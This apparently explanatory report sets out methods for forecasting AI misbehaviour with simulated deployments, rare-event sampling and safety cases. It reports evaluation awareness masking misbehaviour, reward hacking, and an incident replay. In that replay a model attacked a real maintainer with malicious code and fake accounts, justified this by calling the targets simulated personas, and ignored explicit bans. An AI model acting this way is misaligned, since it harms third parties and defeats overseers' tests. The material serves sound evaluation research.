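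The simulation was about right for customers who eventually bought. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Customers weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Real customers tended to say they were busy and then stop replying, while simulated ones asked about the price.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient. This cut the average error to about a fifth, but largely by making the eventual buyers too reluctant, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. In a safety test, simulated users could likewise be as patient as real ones on average, while the simulated versions of the few people who keep pushing a model until it fails are much too easily satisfied. The replica would then forecast too few failures.

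## Does a model behave differently when it can tell it is in a replica?

Errors in the simulated tools and users would arise even if the model never noticed that it was in a replica. But a language model may notice, because a small clue in its input, such as a question phrased like an exam, can reveal that it is being tested. Nothing in a simulated driver's input indicates that the road is simulated, so the driver behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it.

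Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is in a test. It distorts a forecast only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the replica's conversations as tests. If it misbehaves at rate t in those and at rate u in the rest, the replica measures

measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × t

The developer wants to know u, the failure rate in conversations the model treats as real, because it will usually treat real users as real. Suppose u is 40 per 100,000. If the model recognises half of the replica's conversations as simulated and has no failures in them, the replica measures 20 per 100,000. The replica can also overestimate the rate. The model may take less care when its actions appear to affect nobody, which would make t, the failure rate in conversations it recognises as simulated, larger than u.

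### Three measures of awareness

Deployment simulation should give few clues, since real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2. They compared its real conversations, its simulated replies and its answers to a range of ordinary tests, from maths exams to tests for scheming, and they measured awareness in three ways:

- Detection when asked: a separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole conversation and decides whether it came from real use or a test.
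- Stated belief: a monitor searches the chain of thought for explicit reasoning that the model is in a test.
- Metagaming: another monitor looks for reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader would accept.

The rates in simulated deployment were all within 2.6-fold of those in real use, which gives the upper limits in the last column.

| Measure | Real use | Ordinary tests | Upper limit in simulated deployment |
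|---|---|---|---|
| Detection when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% | 14% |
| Stated belief | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none found in capability tests | 0.05% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.31% |

The detector relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations largely involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

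Even if GPT-5.2 had behaved perfectly in every simulated conversation that looked like a test, the measured rate would have been at most about 14% too low, which is small next to the method's typical 1.5-fold error. In the ordinary tests, where nearly every conversation looked like a test, the same behaviour could have hidden nearly all the misbehaviour. This calculation assumes that misbehaviour is equally likely in conversations that look like tests and those that don't, which may be wrong. For example, a request for help with a crime could both make misbehaviour more likely and make the conversation look like a test.

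Tests written from scratch can be hard for models to recognize. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a test setting whose transcripts models could not reliably tell from those of real deployment (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

### What similar rates leave open

A replica can change a model's behavior even when the model does not appear to recognize it as a test. GPT-5.4's outputs in the simulation rarely described the situation as a test, yet the forecast rate of calculator hacking was far too low.

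The awareness comparison also used an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues from another model's replies and might notice that they don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring. When continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, GPT-5.4 stated that it was in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. Both rates are well below GPT-5.2's 10.3. But these models come from one family, and the detector was GPT-5.2, so a more perceptive model might find clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

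A model's stated reasoning may not reveal that it recognizes a test either. Anthropic describes the evaluation awareness of Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal signals. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the models carry information that distinguishes the two, whether or not they mention it. This doesn't establish that they know they are being tested, because the probe may respond to an exam-like format from which the model draws no conclusion.

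### Changing awareness on purpose

Researchers can test whether awareness matters by changing it and seeing whether behaviour changes too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and the model behaved in the test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its usual behaviour, and that someone with access to its internals can sometimes remove the difference. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary models, because the team had trained this model to do it.

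The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is in a test has little effect on its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that how well a model spots tests doesn't predict whether it acts on what it has spotted, or how well it can control this. A model could therefore spot nearly every test and still behave as it would in ordinary work, so a detection rate of 99% doesn't by itself make a test's results wrong.

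A model's awareness that it is being tested makes the results hard to defend. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Williams and colleagues found that this awareness influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment, according to the monitors that read its reasoning.

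### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, AISI tested how well Mythos 5 could hack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

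Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

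Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the situation. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The team made such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the target. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

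With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 correctly answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but the attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16, the model still prepared or attempted an attack in every run. The team then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack. It still did so in 3 of 25 runs, which is far fewer but still a lot for an explicit ban.

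The other models in the main comparison were less extreme, but six of the seven, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question's wording. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Belief or excuse?

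Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, settling on whatever conclusion let it continue. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models made about the maintainer, and all 15 pointed towards a simulation. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although Anthropic had deployed the model that June. It also argued that no proper exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise. As the task went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

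The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because it relies on the model's own reasoning and answers, and the team had no access to Anthropic's training records. If it is right, a monitor that counts statements like "this is only a simulation" is partly counting excuses, and the statements may result from the decision to attack rather than cause it.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding misconduct because the model said that nothing was real, since models can be wrong about where they are. According to an OpenAI figure they cite, simulation awareness appears in 0.76% of real traffic inside that company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration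 mistake had connected them to the open internet.

### How far a replay can be trusted

Replaying an incident has a large advantage over studying its record because researchers can change one thing and run the same moment 25 times. Without the replay, researchers could easily have blamed the attack on a misunderstanding about who was real and tried to fix it by giving models better information, which would probably have failed.

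The attack rates are less useful as forecasts. Each continuation started when Mythos 5 was already about to attack, so a rate of 100% means that it went on to attack every time, but doesn't measure how often it would reach that point. In the original test, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only about a fifth of runs. The replay also changed some of the original text. The model's own summary had described real people and places in words like "persona" and "sim", and the team replaced these with neutral wording in every version, including the one with no clarifications, so they didn't measure how much the original wording had contributed.

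To test whether the failure was more general, the team also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges with simulated tools. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
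| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Awareness could be making some of these figures too high and others too low. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that its tools were fake, and it might attack less if it thought they were real, so 32% could be too high. The zero for Opus 5.5 could be too low, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% when the team asked afterwards. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low for a different reason, since most of its runs hit the text limit before they finished.

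In its report, AISI concludes only that it can't confidently credit the newer models' improvement to better alignment. This is more cautious than the account in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement.

This limits what a developer can learn by running an old incident on a new model. An attack reveals a problem, but if the model doesn't attack, either the fault may be fixed or the model may have recognised the test, perhaps because it had read about the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often suspected a simulation. A developer could use Hua and colleagues' technique on Opus 5.5, adjusting its activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, and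 then run the replay again. If the attacks came back, awareness would be the likely explanation for their earlier absence, unless the adjustment had also damaged the model's judgement.

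## Can a replica reveal failures that are rare or have never happened?

A developer using a replica can miss a failure in three ways. She may know what to look for but simulate too few conversations for it to appear. She may not recognise a new kind of failure when it appears. Or the failure may need a situation that her logs don't contain, such as a user asking the model to pay a bill, when the logs come from an old model that couldn't pay bills. Simulating more conversations can help with rare failures and unrecognised ones, but replaying logs won't add a situation that never occurred.

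### Too rare for the sample

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or just under 10%. A service that handled a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily.

A developer who finds no failures in a million conversations can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million, which in this example is 30 times the true rate. She would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. Measuring how often a rare failure occurs takes far more conversations. According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), a paper on driving, estimating a one-in-a-million event with a relative error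 of 1% takes 10 billion simulations. A relative error of 10% still takes 100 million.

### Oversampling the risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which skews the sample towards conversations that are likely to go wrong and then corrects for the skew. Suppose tools fail in 1% of an agent's conversations, and the agent cheats in 1 in 1,000 of those and never in the rest, so it cheats in 1 in 100,000 conversations overall. A developer who sampled 20,000 conversations at random would get about 200 with a failed tool, and probably no cheating. With stratified sampling, the developer instead takes 10,000 conversations with a failed tool and 10,000 without.

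| | Tool failed | No tool failed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the sample | 50% | 50% |
| Cases of cheating found | 10 | 0 |
| Weight of each conversation | 0.02 | 1.98 |

Ten cases in 20,000 would be 50 per 100,000, which is 50 times too high. To correct this, she weights each conversation by its kind's share of real use divided by that kind's share of the sample. The weights of the ten cases then add up to 0.2, and 0.2 in 20,000 is 1 per 100,000. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual conversations or replies instead of groups.

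The correction can fail if the agent also misbehaves in conversations that looked safe. Suppose it also cheats in one in 100,000 of the conversations where no tool failed. That nearly doubles the true rate, but nine in ten samples of 10,000 such conversations would contain no cheating, and the estimate would stay at about 1 per 100,000. In the tenth, a single case would count as much as 99 cases from conversations where a tool did fail, and the estimate would jump to about 11 per 100,000. If she had left out the conversations where no tool failed, no weighting could have recovered their failures. The method in DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* therefore always draws part of the sample from normal operation.

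### Provoking the model

A failure can also be rare because the model picks its words partly at random and answers the same request safely almost every time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

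They used importance sampling to measure these small probabilities more cheaply. They adjusted the model's activations to make a less safe version, collected replies from that, and weighted each harmful reply by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version gives a certain reply once in 50 tries and the original gives it once in 50,000, each time the unsafe version gives it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

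An unsafe version of the model helps only if it fails in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues blend some of the original model into it so that it can still give any reply the original could, but some of those replies may not appear in 500 samples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether replies provoked from a small model resemble the ones it produces unprovoked. The team generated a billion ordinary replies to find enough natural examples of behaviours such as swearing. No method closely matched the natural replies with little computation. Instructing the model to misbehave took little computation, but the results stayed unlike the natural ones. Training it on natural examples came closer, but took about a million runs of the model, mostly to find the examples.

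Long conversations make the problem worse, because each step multiplies the weight by another ratio. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 10% at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the weight reaches nearly 14,000, and a few such replies can dominate the estimate. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* points out that limiting the ratio at each step doesn't limit the product. Importance sampling therefore suits short chat replies better than it suits a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

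Another approach is to break a rare event into likelier steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to study runaway replies that waste computing power. Roughly, the team keeps the prompts that drew the longest tenth of replies, generates variations on them, and repeats. Because each round keeps one in ten, three rounds reach a one-in-1,000 event. The method needed as few as 200 test replies and worked on commercial models whose internals the team couldn't see. But the prompts were strings of words drawn from an artificial distribution, and the team warns against reading the results as rates in real use. The results are more useful for comparing models.

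### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Researchers at Anthropic tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the failure. Among more prompts, the worst one is usually worse, and they found that it gets worse in a regular way. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is

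score = −ln(−ln p)

and the worst prompt's score tends to rise by a fixed amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the number of zeros by a third, from six to four. The forecast applies the same one-third cut to each further tenfold increase, giving about 2.7 zeros and then 1.8. The real method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

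The team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the rest must have been off by much more than the average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts are a particular problem because they give false reassurance.

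Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but isn't what a developer cares about. In a smaller test, the team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method was also good at predicting whether some system prompt would make a model choose a power-seeking answer, though only on multiple-choice questions.

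The Leeds crash forecasts also extrapolated from extreme cases, but they fitted the shape of the curve to the data, and at one junction the curve stopped short of a collision. Jones and colleagues fix the shape in advance, using one that puts no upper limit on scores. Their method therefore can't rule out a failure from just ten prompts, but it also can't detect a real limit. If a safeguard kept every prompt's chance of causing a failure below one in 1,000, the method might still predict prompts with a higher chance.

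Both methods assume that future extreme cases will arise in the same way as past ones. This assumption can fail if a driver falls asleep and crashes without a near miss first, or if someone invents a kind of trick prompt that was not in the test set. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and the prompts they forecast from the same source, so their results show only that the method works for larger numbers of the same kind of prompt.

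### New faults in familiar conversations

All these methods need a grader that recognises the failure. To find kinds of failure that nobody has listed, OpenAI relies on its automated audit. Williams and colleagues worked out how common a new kind of failure would have to be for the audit to find it, and registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show none above that rate in real use.

They planned to audit about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that the audit would catch any new fault that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new faults and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A fault common enough to appear ten times on average would fall short of ten by chance in 46% of samples. To cut that to 0.5%, it has to be common enough to appear 20 times on average. The threshold is therefore

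20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000

The audit found nothing new, but a fault with a rate just below the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times a day in a service that sends a billion replies a day.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the audit misses nothing above ten cases. If the audit detected only one case in four, the threshold would rise to 11.4 per 100,000. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it detected calculator hacking.

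The threshold also applies to the check after release, when the team had the most data. A simulation of 200,000 conversations, about as many as the team took from GPT-5.2, would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000. An unrealistic simulation can also produce a fault too rarely to reach the threshold. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was far too low, and at that rate the fault would have appeared only about three times in 200,000 conversations. If the fault had been new in that release, the audit might well have missed it.

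### Situations missing from the logs

Suppose a company's new model can pay bills. The developer can add a payment tool to the replica and replay last month's conversations, but hardly anyone in them asks for a payment, because the old model couldn't make one. Oversampling doesn't help, because there are too few payment requests to oversample. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a corrected sample wouldn't be enough if new abilities bring risks that old conversations don't trigger.

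She has to invent some conversations. Her staff, or another model, could write requests to pay a forged invoice or to split a bill with someone who hasn't agreed. Testing the model on these might show that it pays forged invoices one time in 500. But she doesn't know how often real users will bring it a forged invoice. If she guesses between one conversation in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the model would pay a forged invoice in between two in a million and two in 100 million conversations. That range is far too wide to be a forecast, but it may be enough to justify a spending limit.

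Searching for prompts that break the model has a similar drawback. Eshra and colleagues write that automated red teaming, in which software searches for such prompts, finds extreme failures but does not estimate how likely they are. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. Invented scenarios are also easier for a model to recognise as tests.

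Still, some failures would probably never appear in replayed chats. Xun and colleagues cite OpenAI models that broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't set tasks like that. To find such a failure beforehand, a developer has to imagine the situation or let a small group of real users try the new ability and collect their conversations, at some risk to them.

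### Users who react

People change what they ask once they have seen how a model answers. A user whose request the model refuses may try again in different words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful reply rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most effective rewording. Recorded conversations include second attempts, but those users were responding to the old model's refusals. People can also share a wording that works on the new model, and its frequency in the old logs is then a poor guide to how often the new model will receive it.

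A model's own replies change the conversation too. A new model might agree slightly too readily with a user's delusions, and over 30 replies the user may grow more certain and ask for more. In OpenAI's replay, the new model writes only the last reply, in a conversation where the old model may have avoided encouraging the delusions, so the replay could miss this effect.

In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. This is some evidence that simulating only one turn is enough to estimate average rates in ordinary chat, where many prefixes already come from the middle of long conversations. But simulated users may be too easily satisfied to cause failures that build up slowly, and better detection of rare spirals might change the average rate too little to notice.

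### Several agents at once

A group of AI agents can fail even when each agent behaves acceptably. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, because treating enough patients would cost at least $1,445 on average, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

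In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all using the same model. The share of cases caught by the team's programs was lower than the single agent's by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, and about one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer could not have predicted the team's results from the single agent's behaviour, or from the team's behaviour on the other task.

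Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis gap on diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts, so they were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. The single agent's average lead across models shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have exaggerated the link. The explanation also fitted the news task less well. Mutual review and group chats did not reliably help. Giving one agent authority over safety, along with a written safety specification, worked best.

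The agents in that study shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these groups with a single coordinator acting for everyone. With Claude Opus 5, agents sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As groups of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

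Some of the failures depended on timing. In one set of tasks, agents placed a group order or booking in which one user had made a special request, sometimes for medical reasons. The agent placing the order was sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Replaying the agent's last reply would show a sensible response to everything it had read. When failed runs were rerun without changes, Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of them, compared with 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

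Separate agents did not always do worse. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A developer who tested only the original instructions would have underestimated how well the same model could perform.

Accurately knowing each agent's misbehaviour rate may not be enough to predict how a group behaves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, and a group completed every job if at least six chose one service and at least two chose the other. Each agent received a random number to help it choose. In two of the four models tested, agents picked each service about as often when the whole group had the same number as when each agent had its own, but the groups' results differed markedly. Agents that react alike to the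 same number tend to crowd into the same service.

A replica can simulate a whole team of agents, as these experiments do. But the developer has to know how customers will arrange their agents, and the runs take a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 46 million per run. At that rate, a developer would need about 30,000 runs and 1.4 trillion tokens for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

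## What evidence should a replica provide before anyone relies on it?

To use a count of failures in a replica as evidence about real users, a developer has to assume, for instance, that future conversations will resemble the replayed ones and that the grader detects the failures it should. Singh and colleagues offer a way to list such assumptions and rate the evidence for each. They wrote it for "AI sandboxes", which they define broadly as bounded, monitored test environments, so it covers simulations and digital twins as well as supervised trials.

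### From a result to a claim

They divide a sandbox into eight parts: the system under test, its surroundings, the boundary, the conditions testers can vary, the measurements, the ways to intervene, the records, and the remaining risks. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot's real gripper handles a load inside a guarded area. The testers vary where objects lie and how late commands arrive, and a relay trips if the gripper presses too hard. The testers never test contact with a person, so that risk remains. Records matter because a missing calibration file can make a complete set of force readings useless as evidence of safe contact.

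Suppose a developer wants to claim that her new model will give harmful advice in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 replies. She replays 200,000 of last month's conversations, and an automatic grader flags 8 of the new replies, or 4 per 100,000. Allowing for chance, the rate in the replica is probably between 2 and 8 per 100,000, so the claim holds there. Extending it to real users requires six assumptions. The evidence and grades in this table are invented.

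| Assumption | What it means here | The developer's evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The model behaves in the replica as it would in the live service | She simulated the model now in use, and its rate closely matched its live record | Strong |
| Coverage | The sample includes the kinds of conversation that lead to harmful advice | A random sample of chats, but none with attached files | Moderate |
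| Observability | The grader recognises harmful advice | Doctors agreed with all 8 flags, but nobody looked for cases the grader missed | Weak |
| Containment | The test can't harm anyone | The replica has no link to live systems | Strong |
| Transfer | Results from last month's conversations will hold for next month's | One earlier forecast, which was three times too low | Weak |
| Governance | Someone able to judge the evidence reviews it before the decision | The safety team reviewed a partial record | Moderate |

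Singh and colleagues grade fifteen narrower properties, such as timing and network realism, but combine the grades in the same way. A claim gets the lowest grade among the supports it needs. This claim needs all the supports except containment, so its grade is the lowest of the other five, which is Weak. It doesn't need containment because a leak could hurt people without making the measured rate wrong.

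To improve the grade for observability, the developer could mix 200 replies that doctors have already judged harmful into the replies the grader checks, and count how many it catches. If it catches only half, her estimate doubles to 8 per 100,000 and the top of the range rises to about 16, so she has to drop the claim. If it catches 190, the grade for observability rises to Strong, but the claim is still Weak because of transfer.

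She could also make a narrower claim, such as "The grader flagged 4 in 100,000 replies to a sample of last month's chats." This isn't a prediction, so it doesn't depend on transfer. Singh and colleagues narrow claims in the same way. One of their examples is the claim that an AI agent is safe to use with real accounts because it completed tasks on simulated websites. They grade this claim Absent because the tests include no evidence about containing the agent when the accounts are real. The same tests can still support a claim that the agent completes tasks with the simulated tools.

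### Problems with the weakest-link rule

The rule doesn't account for how wrong a forecast can be before the claim fails. With a forecast of 4 per 100,000 and a limit of 10, the claim fails if the forecast is 2.5 times too low. Suppose the developer had instead simulated two million replies and found two harmful ones. Even after allowing for chance, the forecast would have to be about 28 times too low before the claim failed, which is more than OpenAI's worst error for GPT-5.4 (21-fold). That claim would be much safer, but it would still be Weak because the evidence for transfer would be the same.

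In another respect, the rule is too lenient. Two Moderate supports could each have an undetected twofold error in the same direction, producing a fourfold error in the forecast, and the claim would still be graded Moderate. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that grading every support Strong doesn't prove that the supports are enough together. They also stress that the grade isn't a probability of safety.

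The grades also depend on judgement. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether one earlier forecast justifies grading transfer Weak or Moderate, or about which supports are necessary. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and forbid dropping a support because its grade is inconvenient. They grade a support Absent if there isn't enough public evidence to assess it. This caution is sensible, but an outsider could give a well-tested replica the lowest grade because the developer keeps the tests private. The paper's worked examples contain no new experiments, so they don't show whether claims with higher grades are true more often.

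### What carmakers must show

Regulators of automated driving already accept simulations as evidence, on certain conditions. The EU's rule for approving fully automated vehicles dates from 2022, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also carries a March 2026 amendment to its annex on testing. The 2022 text, also on EUR-Lex, has a section on the credibility of "virtual toolchains", the sets of simulation software that manufacturers use. The manufacturer has to document:

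- the data it used to validate the simulation, and how they cover the functions it simulates
- how it calibrated the simulation's parameters
- its assumptions, the known limitations and the sources of uncertainty
- the scenarios it used for validation and the limits of their parameters
- why the gap it tolerates between simulated and real results is acceptable for the purpose of the test
- why it trusts the people who validate and run the simulation

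The manufacturer must also store every version of the simulation that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to its version. AI developers could adopt this requirement with little effort. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because its simulation software had changed too much.

How closely an assessor examines a simulation depends on how badly an error could hurt people and how much the results influence the driving system. The assessment ends by defining an "envelope", the conditions under which the manufacturer may use the simulation as evidence. For instance, a simulation validated on dry roads at up to 60 km/h might count as evidence for those conditions but not for snow.

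The same annex describes track tests of the real vehicle. In one, other vehicles cut in at various distances and speeds, including cases where a collision is unavoidable. In another, a pedestrian who is hidden at first walks across a parking facility at 5 km/h. These tests of the driving system can also test the simulator if the manufacturer simulates the same runs. Suppose the car stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian on the track and 3.4 metres short in the simulation. That 0.4-metre error hardly matters in this test, but in a scenario where the simulated car stops only 0.3 metres short, an error of the same size could mean that the real car would collide.

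The manufacturer proposes and justifies the tolerance, whereas the US criteria for traffic simulations base theirs on the variation between real days. The EU text also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulation to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them, which no finite set of tests can fully establish. Track tests make that more plausible for similar manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to test.

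International rules now have similar requirements. A UN forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". A parallel set of UN rules calls for virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft of those rules relied on audits of how manufacturers manage safety instead of explicit performance targets, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

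An AI developer could adopt most of this but has no test track. The closest equivalent is a small release to real users, which puts those users at risk.

### Registering forecasts and reporting misses

A developer registers a forecast by recording the predicted rates, the grading procedure and the scoring method in a dated document before she sees the outcome. This prevents her from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. Suppose she could reasonably have run the simulation in ten ways, each with a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real variants overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

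Because OpenAI registered its hypotheses for GPT-5.4, readers know that the simulation failed its main test and that it did well on large changes. A developer that doesn't want to publish a forecast before a release can publish a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the document. When the developer later publishes the forecast, outsiders can check that it is the original.

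Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish forecasts and their outcomes in system cards. To be useful, such a report has to include every category in the original forecast and any important new kind of misbehaviour that appeared after the release. A developer who reported only the categories that changed a lot would leave out the ones where OpenAI's simulation did worst compared with assuming no change.

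A developer can't check a replica's forecast against real use if she decides not to release the model. Suppose two models would each misbehave 10 times per 100,000 replies in real use, but the replica happens to forecast 5 for one and 20 for the other, so the developer releases the first and shelves the second. She later finds that the first forecast was half the true rate, but she never learns that the second was double it. A record limited to released models will therefore tend to make a replica's forecasts look more optimistic than they are overall. She should still publish the forecast for the shelved model, marked as one that nobody can check.

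### Who gets to see the conversations

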